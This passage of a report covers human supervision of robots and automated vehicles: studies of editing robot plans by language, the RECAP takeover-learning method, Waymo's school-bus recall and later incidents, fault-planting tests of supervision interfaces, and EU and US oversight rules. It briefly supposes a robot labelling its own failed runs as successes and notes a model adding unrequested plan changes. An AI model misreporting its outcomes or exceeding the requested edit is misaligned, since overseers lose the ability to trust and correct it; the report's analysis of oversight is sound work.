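Ten people then used the system to extend a wiping movement from the top part of the tray to the whole surface. Four had never programmed a robot. They made 24 requests:

| User's rating of the edited plan | Requests |
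|---|---|
| Satisfied | 17 |
| Partly satisfied | 4 |
| Not satisfied | 3 |

In the partly satisfying cases, the model either made only some of the requested changes or added unrequested ones. After the three unsatisfactory edits, users restored the previous version and continued from there. After an average of 2.4 requests, all ten users had a plan with which the robot cleaned the tray.

The additions are harder to catch than the omissions, because a user who checks only the part they asked about won't see them. One participant was only partly satisfied with an edit that the experimenter considered correct. The plan lacked two positions needed to finish the tray, but the participant hadn't asked for them.

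The study shows that people can correct a short plan this way, but it had no comparison group that edited the tree by hand or gave a second demonstration. Merlo and colleagues also had GPT-4o write 20 requests to pour more or less water, then tested whether it could carry them out. The experimenter judged 17 of the edits satisfactory. Real users might phrase their requests in ways the model handles less well.

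In one failure, the request "Could you leave a little less space in the glass?" led the model to change the plan to pour less water, possibly because of the word "less". Even an approved edit could go wrong. For "Keep pouring water until the glass is fuller", the model added pouring steps, but these plans have no conditions, so the robot never checks the water level and would pour the same amount into a glass that was almost full.

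### Learning from corrections and takeovers

Retraining a robot can change how it behaves in many tasks, whereas editing its plan fixes only one. In *Yell At Your Robot* (2024), Lucy Xiaoyang Shi and colleagues used one model to choose short instructions and another to turn them into movement. A person can temporarily replace the first model's instruction by saying, for example, "move a bit to the left". The software saves this correction with the camera images and later trains the first model to give the same instruction in similar situations. This works only if the second model can already carry out the spoken instruction.

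A takeover can teach a movement that is hard to describe. In November 2025, Physical Intelligence, the company that developed π0.5, published a method called RECAP, which works roughly as follows:

1. The robot attempts the task many times. Each run receives a label for success or failure, and a person can take over when the robot makes a mistake.
2. A neural network learns from these runs to estimate how close the robot is to finishing.
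3. The software marks each action as good or bad, depending on whether it brought the robot closer than expected. It marks everything a person did during a takeover as good.
4. The robot's model trains on all the actions together with their marks. In use, it receives the mark "good" and produces actions of that kind.

Physical Intelligence tested its own method and reports that on some of the hardest tasks, the method more than doubled the number completed in a given time and roughly halved the failure rate.

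RECAP depends on the person acting correctly after taking over. If they grasp the wrong bowl, the robot learns this as a good action. RECAP also depends on accurate outcome labels. If the robot in the earlier example labelled its own runs and always reported success, it would learn from the tenth of runs that failed as if they had succeeded.

### Corrections that fade or spread

A correction lasts only if the software saves it somewhere that the next run will use. If the supervisor deletes the wine glass only from tonight's plan, the robot may include it again tomorrow when it writes a new plan from the same instruction. A saved correction can also be applied too broadly. If the supervisor says "leave the glass" because a guest is still drinking, a robot that saves this as a permanent rule will stop clearing glasses, even after guests have finished with them.

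The words of a correction often don't show how far it should apply. An interface could ask whether it applies only today, always for this glass, or always for every glass. It could then test the proposed rule on earlier runs and show which ones would have changed. Suppose a rule against putting glasses in the basket would have changed 30 of the last 200 runs, and in 12 of those the supervisor had gladly accepted a plastic tumbler in the basket (illustrative figures). The supervisor would notice that the rule is too broad before the robot follows it.

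Retraining makes it harder to predict how a correction will affect other situations, because nobody can read the new rule in the network. The developers have to retest tasks that the robot could already do, and test cases that resemble the corrected one but require the old behaviour.

### Waymo's school-bus recall

When a company updates a whole fleet, the update changes thousands of machines, whether it corrects a mistake or introduces one. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) gives Waymo's explanation of one such mistake. Waymo's cars had a rule to avoid blocking "priority vehicles", including public buses and school buses. A software release dated August 20, 2025 changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. As a result, a car waiting for a school bus could determine that it was blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and drive on while the bus still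 had its stop arm out.

The rule had not caused this behaviour until a change in another part of the software made the cars apply it in the wrong situations. Testing only the changed part might therefore not have revealed the problem.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Mid-September 2025 | The August release reaches the fleet broadly |
| September 22 | First known case: a car slows to 5 mph for a school bus, then drives on too early |
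| October 17 | NHTSA opens an investigation |
| October 30 | Waymo decides to install a correction outside its normal release schedule |
| November 5 to 17 | Waymo updates all affected cars |
| December 10 | Waymo files a recall covering 3,067 driving systems |
| November 6, 2026 | NHTSA opens a query into whether the remedy worked |

NHTSA began its investigation because of a media report about a Waymo car in Atlanta. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) describes the car stopping at first, then driving around the front of the bus, near students getting off, and along the bus's left side. Waymo's cars were covering about two million miles a week, so the agency considered earlier similar incidents highly likely.

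The corrected software no longer puts the rule about blocking other vehicles ahead of staying still for a school bus. Waymo finished installing it on every affected car by November 17, more than three weeks before it filed the recall, and nobody had to bring a car in. The dates of later incidents therefore need to be compared with November 17, not with the date of the recall.

### Incidents after the correction

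The recall report attributes 12 citations to this fault, all between September 25 and November 14, and mentions no collisions. The Austin school district had counted more incidents. Tanya Topka, director of NHTSA's Office of Defects Investigation, emailed Waymo about a letter listing 19 and asked whether the company had a fix and planned a recall. Some of the incidents not included in the recall report may have had a different cause.

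Waymo's cars continued to pass stopped school buses illegally. The district told CBS News that Waymo had received its 20th citation as of December 1 (*U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses*, 2025). *Waymo cars breaking law in Austin despite software update, new video shows* (The Independent) reports at least 22 recorded cases, the latest on December 19, with children visible in seven of the videos. *Waymo driverless vehicles continue to illegally pass school buses* (School Transportation News) reports 24 cases by mid-January.

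At least one of these illegal passes had a different immediate cause, the remote agent's wrong "No" on January 12. Correcting the rule about blocking other vehicles could not have prevented that. Counting every illegal pass as the same fault would hide this difference. NHTSA had already asked Waymo the month before, in *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), to describe the role of remote assistance and how the company makes changes to the assistance interface.

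The three meanings of "done" also apply to the recall. Waymo finished installing the software and reported success. According to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025), the company believed that its cars now performed better than human drivers around school buses. NHTSA is trying to establish whether the cars now reliably wait for school buses.

### What the regulator's query can show

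The query covers 2,895 vehicles. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after Waymo said the remedy was complete. The agency will assess whether the remedy was adequate and determine what caused the later incidents. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) points out that opening a query is not a finding that the remedy failed. The blog, which says it read the filing, adds that NHTSA keeps the total number of incidents confidential.

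That "most" of the incidents happened after the correction doesn't show whether they became more or less frequent, because that period was longer. The faulty release was in broad use for about nine weeks before November 17, and there were perhaps 35 weeks of school between then and the query. If the incidents were split almost evenly between the two periods, the weekly rate fell to about a quarter of what it had been (9 / 35). If the split was the same but the later incidents all happened by the end of March, in about 15 school weeks, the rate fell to 60% (9 / 15). If three quarters of all the incidents happened in those 15 weeks, the rate nearly doubled (3 × 9 / 15 = 1.8). These estimates assume that the number of cars stayed the same and that all the earlier incidents happened within the nine weeks.

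A better measure would be the share of encounters with stopped school buses in which a car drove past illegally. NHTSA asked in its information request how often each vehicle had encountered a stopped school bus. Waymo has publicly given only a rough figure. Blad (2026), in *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities*, quotes Waymo's chief safety officer as writing that the cars safely navigate "thousands of school bus encounters weekly". With so many encounters, even a rare error will keep producing incidents.

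In response to the query, Waymo said it had received no citations since March 2026. This is encouraging, but the count includes only illegal passes that somebody recorded and cited. The first known case in the recall report led to no citation, and Waymo found it through its own monitoring. That period also includes the summer holidays, when cars encounter fewer school buses.

While the cause is uncertain, a company can restrict where or when its machines operate. The Austin school district asked Waymo to stop driving in the district while students were getting on and off buses. A district spokesperson told CBS News that Waymo refused. A pause would have reduced the number of rides Waymo gave, but it would have prevented illegal passes at those times, whether the software or a remote agent caused them.

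Waymo's cars have stopped using freeways after a different fault, partly on a regulator's orders. Engadget's *Waymo recalls robotaxis after they drove into closed freeway lanes* reports that California's Department of Motor Vehicles banned them from the state's freeways after three had entered closed construction zones. Earlier the same year, Waymo had recalled its cars for a similar fault and later resumed freeway service. Freeway driving remains paused while Waymo works on a remedy for the new recall.

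## Testing whether a supervision interface works

A supervision interface needs to be tested before deployment to find out whether supervisors notice when the robot is wrong and whether their interventions improve the result. A demonstration in which the robot clears a table is weak evidence that the interface works, because a good robot can succeed even with a bad interface.

### What each measure misses

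| Measure | How to take it | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Task success | Share of runs that end in the intended state | Whether the supervisor contributed anything |
| Time | Minutes from the first instruction to the confirmed result | Time saved by approving plans unread |
| Errors caught before the run | Share of faulty plans the supervisor rejects or corrects | Faults that appear only when the robot moves |
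| Errors caught during the run | Share of failures in which the supervisor acts in time | Needless stops in good runs |
| Wrong interventions | Share of good runs the supervisor rejects, stops or spoils | Failures that nobody reacted to |
| Workload (NASA-TLX) | Ratings of mental, physical and time demands, effort, frustration and own performance | Whether a low score comes from a clear display or from not looking |
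| Situation awareness (SAGAT) | Answers to questions during a pause in a simulation | Whether the person would act on what they know |

The share of errors that a supervisor catches is of little use without the share of wrong interventions, because a supervisor who stops the robot in every run catches every error but prevents the robot from finishing any work.

Mica Endsley, who defined the three levels of situation awareness, also developed the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT). The tester freezes a simulation at a random moment, blanks the screens and asks questions such as "What is the left gripper holding?" and "What will the robot do next?", then compares the answers with the true state. This reveals when a supervisor is looking at the screen without following the run. But SAGAT needs a simulation that can be paused, and people may learn from the questions what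 to watch for. It also relies on memory, so a supervisor who knows where to find a fact on the screen can still score badly.

### Why confidence can rise while errors pass

People rate an interface by what they experienced, which doesn't include errors they never noticed. A clear, fluent display can therefore make supervisors feel more in control, as *SHRIMP*'s editable plan did, whether or not it helps them catch errors.

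Neil Perry, Megha Srivastava, Deepak Kumar and Dan Boneh measured both confidence and errors in a 2023 study. They gave security-related programming tasks to 47 people, some of whom had an AI assistant. Those with the assistant wrote less secure code overall, yet were more likely to believe their code was secure. A person who approves a generated robot program is in a similar position, though the study involved no robots.

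People can also give poor ratings to an interface that helps them, so a company that chooses by questionnaire might discard the better one. In 2021, Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos had 199 people make decisions with advice from a simulated AI that was sometimes wrong. Some versions of the interface made people think before accepting the advice, for example by having them decide for themselves first. People followed wrong advice less often with these versions than with simple explanations, but they gave the worst ratings to the versions that helped most.

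### Planting faults

Counting natural failures has two drawbacks. They are rare, and the tester may not know about the ones that everybody missed. With planted faults, the tester knows exactly what there was to notice. Each layer needs its own, since a supervisor who reads plans well may be poor at judging a grasp:

| Where the fault is | Example at the table | Correct response |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence | The supervisor says "not the glasses", and the transcript drops "not" | Correct the text |
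| Task plan | The blue bowl goes in before the green one | Swap the steps |
| Parameters | The grasp point lies outside the rim | Move it |
| Movement | The gripper closes beside the bowl | Stop the arm or repeat the grasp |
| The robot's question | "Is this bowl empty?", about a bowl of soup | Answer "No", when the usual answer is "Yes" |
| Report of the result | "Task complete", with a bowl beside the basket | Reject the report |

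A test could then run as follows:

1. Recruit people like the future supervisors. If care workers will supervise the robot, engineering students are a poor substitute. Give them the training, the shift length and the number of robots they will have in practice.
2. Begin with routine runs, so that people get used to a robot that usually succeeds.
3. Plant faults in random runs, without telling people which ones.
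4. Give different groups different fault rates, for example 20%, 5% and 1% of runs.
5. Record when each person reacts and what they do, in good runs as well as faulty ones.
6. Repeat the test after several weeks of use.

The share of faulty plans in a test matters because people miss more of what they rarely see. Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner showed this in 2005 by having people search cluttered images for tools. People missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30% when only one image in a hundred did. A test in which half the plans are faulty will therefore make an interface look better than it is.

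Testing at a realistic fault rate takes a long time. If 2% of runs contain a fault, a test with 60 faults needs 3,000 runs, or 250 hours at five minutes each. A company can run most of the test at a high fault rate and a smaller part at a realistic one, to estimate how much worse people do when faults are rare.

Supervision interfaces can also be tested by planting faults in daily work. In airport X-ray screening, software inserts pictures of weapons into the images of real bags, then displays a message that the weapon was a test. A robotaxi company could mix recorded scenes with live requests for help, provided that the agent's answers to them never reach a real car and the tests pause when a queue forms. Planted faults can test supervisors after weeks of use, which laboratory tests leave out. The operator in the 2018 Uber crash in Tempe knew her route well by that night, and a test of her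 first drive would probably have shown nothing unusual. Planted faults also give supervisors practice, so their results may get worse if the tests stop.

### How many faults a test needs

Suppose supervisors notice all 60 planted faults. The true miss rate could still be well above zero. If it is *p* and the faults are independent, the chance of noticing all *n* of them is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the miss rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

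(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. With 60 faults the bound is 3/60, or 5%. To get it down to 1%, supervisors have to notice about 300 faults without missing any. Each miss makes the result worse:

| Faults missed | Upper bound with 60 faults | Faults needed for a 1% bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.9% | 299 |
| 1 | 7.7% | 473 |
| 2 | 10.1% | 628 |

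Whether a 5% miss rate is good enough depends on the robot. If 2% of its runs fail and supervisors miss 5% of those failures, one run in 1,000 ends in an unnoticed failure. At a miss rate of 1%, it is one in 5,000. The company should set its limit before the test, so that nobody is tempted to choose a limit that fits the result.

A strict limit will also reject good interfaces. With a true miss rate of 0.5%, half the permitted 1%, supervisors would catch all 299 faults only 22% of the time. Using 628 faults and allowing up to two misses raises the chance of passing to about 39%.

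The calculation assumes that one miss doesn't make another more likely. But if ten people see 30 faults each, a single inattentive person can miss several. Statisticians correct for this by dividing the number of faults by 1 + (*m* − 1) × *r*, where *m* is the number of faults per person and *r* measures how similar one person's results are to each other. If *r* is 0.1, for example, 300 faults shared among ten people count as only 77, and the bound rises from 1% to 3.9%. Shared among 100 people, the same 300 faults count as 250, and the bound is 1.2%. You can't estimate *r* from a test with no misses, so it is safer to recruit more people than to show each person more faults.

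The bound also applies only to the mixture of faults in the test. If the test plants 60 faults at each of five layers, the total is 300, but the bound for any one layer is still 5%. The test gives no bound for kinds of fault it didn't include.

### What European law asks of the interface

According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the EU's AI Act requires developers to design the AI systems it classes as high-risk, "including with appropriate human-machine interface tools", so that people can oversee them effectively. The left column below lists what the interface must make possible, "as appropriate and proportionate", and the right column suggests how a robot's interface could do it.

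| What the overseer must be able to do | A way to provide it |
|---|---|
| Understand the system's abilities and limits, and detect anomalies | A list of what the robot can't recognise, and a failure detector |
| Stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much | Planted faults, with feedback on the missed ones |
| Interpret its output correctly | A readable plan that marks uncertain objects |
| Disregard, override or reverse its output | Buttons to reject, edit and undo |
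| Bring it to a halt in a safe state | A stop that doesn't drop the soup |

The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), in force since July 27, 2026, postponed these duties to December 2, 2027 for uses that the Act lists separately, such as remote biometric identification, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products. The Omnibus also moved machinery to the part of the Act that already covered cars, where Article 14 doesn't apply directly. The Commission must write matching requirements into the EU's Machinery Regulation, to apply by August 2, 2028. Article 14 is therefore a preview of future rules for the maker of a warehouse robot, but the maker of a surgical robot may have to comply with it directly because the Omnibus didn't move medical devices.

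The Machinery Regulation itself takes effect earlier, on January 20, 2027, and is more specific. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023) requires autonomous mobile machines, where relevant, to have a "supervisory function", a device through which a remote supervisor receives information and gives limited orders:

- The supervisor must get "a complete and accurate view" of the machine's operation, movement and safe positioning.
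- The device must alert the supervisor to unforeseen or dangerous situations, present or impending, that require intervention.
- The supervisor may only stop the machine, start it, or move it to a safe position and state. Read literally, this rules out sending a cart on a new route through the same function.
- These orders may work only while the supervisor can see the machine and its working area, directly or through cameras, and its protective devices are operational.
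- The machine must not run when the function is inactive.

Other sections apply to machinery in general. Designers should avoid "monitoring that requires lengthy concentration", and foreseeable human errors must not create hazards. Where relevant, an autonomous machine should tell its operators what it will do and why. If one control has several uses, the interface must clearly display which action the control will perform. This requirement addresses mode errors like those a two-purpose joystick can cause.

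A test should concentrate on the alerts, because the supervisor isn't supposed to watch continuously and relies mostly on them to notice problems. Neither Article 14 nor the section on the supervisory function sets a maximum miss rate, so the company has to choose one and justify it.

The Regulation excludes motor vehicles, as well as household appliances for domestic use that other EU product rules cover. A robot that clears tables may therefore be excluded in a family home but would probably be covered in a restaurant.

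### Industrial robots and American rules

The industrial robot standard ISO 10218 mainly protects people near the arm, so meeting it doesn't show that a supervisor will notice when the robot makes a mistake, such as putting the wrong bowl in the basket. In the manual mode used for teaching, the arm may move at no more than 250 millimetres per second, so it travels at most 25 centimetres while a person takes a second to react. The teach pendant needs a three-position switch that lets the arm move only in the middle position, so the arm stops if the person lets go or clenches their hand in fright. Only one control station may command the robot at a time. The 2025 revision incorporated a separate specification for robots that share a workspace with people and added cybersecurity requirements. Following the standard is voluntary unless a law or contract requires it.

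American rules on remote assistance have so far dealt mostly with the people who provide it. California updated its regulations for driverless vehicles on April 28, 2026, according to a hearing paper from the California State Assembly (2026). The California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* lists licensing, permit and training requirements for remote drivers and assistants. Companies must also report when their vehicles become immobilised, and these reports may show how often cars get stuck waiting for help.

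A bill in Congress would go further for driverless trucks. Sidley's *The BUILD America 250 Act* says that remote drivers and assistants would need a commercial vehicle licence and would have to work in the United States, and that some of them would be subject to limits on working hours. FreightWaves' *BUILD America 250 Act hands AV trucks a fed framework* describes the licence requirement more narrowly, as covering only people who perform the driving task, which could exempt assistants who only advise. It adds that nothing changes on the road until the transport department writes a safety standard, which it would have two years to do. Peters, Fischer and Little (2026) report only that a House committee had advanced the bill by June 2026, so their headline, *House Passes Autonomous Vehicles Framework for Commercial Motor Vehicles*, overstates its progress.

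A bill in Washington, D.C. would have let the city regulate fan-out directly. The November 9, 2026 version allowed a city department to set the ratio of remote operators to vehicles, limit operators' hours and require a driver's licence (Rogers, 2026, *DC Ties Robotaxis to Rideshare Drivers’ Right to Organize*). A week later the bill had stalled (Collins, 2026, *Amid Questions About Workforce Development, Autonomous Vehicle Legislation Fails in Committee*). A fixed ratio is easy to enforce, but the workload it permits depends on the rate of help requests from the cars, which is undisclosed.

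A qualified agent can still misread a poorly worded question. The agent who wrongly released the car in Austin was working in Michigan, so a rule requiring agents to be in the United States would not have prevented the error. A test that mixed questions about school buses into the agents' routine work might have exposed the problem in advance.

### Is a required human check worth having?

In 2022, the legal and technology scholar Ben Green examined 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms. He concluded that people are largely unable to provide the oversight these policies expect, and that the policies make flawed algorithms look acceptable. Green studied officials using software rather than robots, but Bainbridge had made a similar point about control rooms decades earlier.

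*Automation bias in the AI Act* criticises the Act's duty to make overseers aware that they may rely on the system too much. It argues that the Act's focus on providers does not adequately address design and context as causes of this bias, and that the duty is hard to enforce. An inspector who finds a warning in the manual still can't check whether a supervisor remembers it at the end of a shift. An interviewee in IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* objects to treating human oversight as a "panacea" that removes any need to worry about the AI.

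No set of cameras can provide the Machinery Regulation's "complete and accurate view" either. The European Union allows for this to some extent, because a manufacturer only has to come as close as possible to an objective that the state of the art makes unattainable.

On the other side, a check doesn't have to be reliable to be useful. Markey (2026), in his letter to the federal regulator, grants that remote operators may be "an important redundancy mechanism", though he warns that they can add new risks without proper safeguards. Simple arithmetic supports both parts of this. Suppose a supervisor catches only 30% of failures and causes two new ones per 1,000 runs by intervening wrongly:

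| Per 1,000 runs (illustrative) | Robot's failures | Caught | Caused by the supervisor | Remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No supervisor | 20 | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| Weak supervisor | 20 | 6 | 2 | 16 |
| Weak supervisor, but the company drops an automatic safeguard | 30 | 9 | 2 | 23 |

The weak check helps in the second row but makes things worse in the third, where the company relies on the person instead of another protection, as Uber did in Tempe.

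The wording of both European laws points towards the second row. Article 14 directs human oversight particularly at risks that persist despite the Act's other requirements. The Machinery Regulation requires an autonomous mobile machine to perform its safety functions by itself even when a supervisor is giving orders, and treats emergency stops as a backup to other protection. This answers part of the critics' objection, because neither law relies on the supervisor to make an unsafe machine safe. But the laws don't stop a company from spending less on automatic safeguards once it has a supervisor to blame. A company can check which row describes its own robot by simulating the same planted faults without a supervisor, with one, and with one but without the safeguard it hopes to save on.
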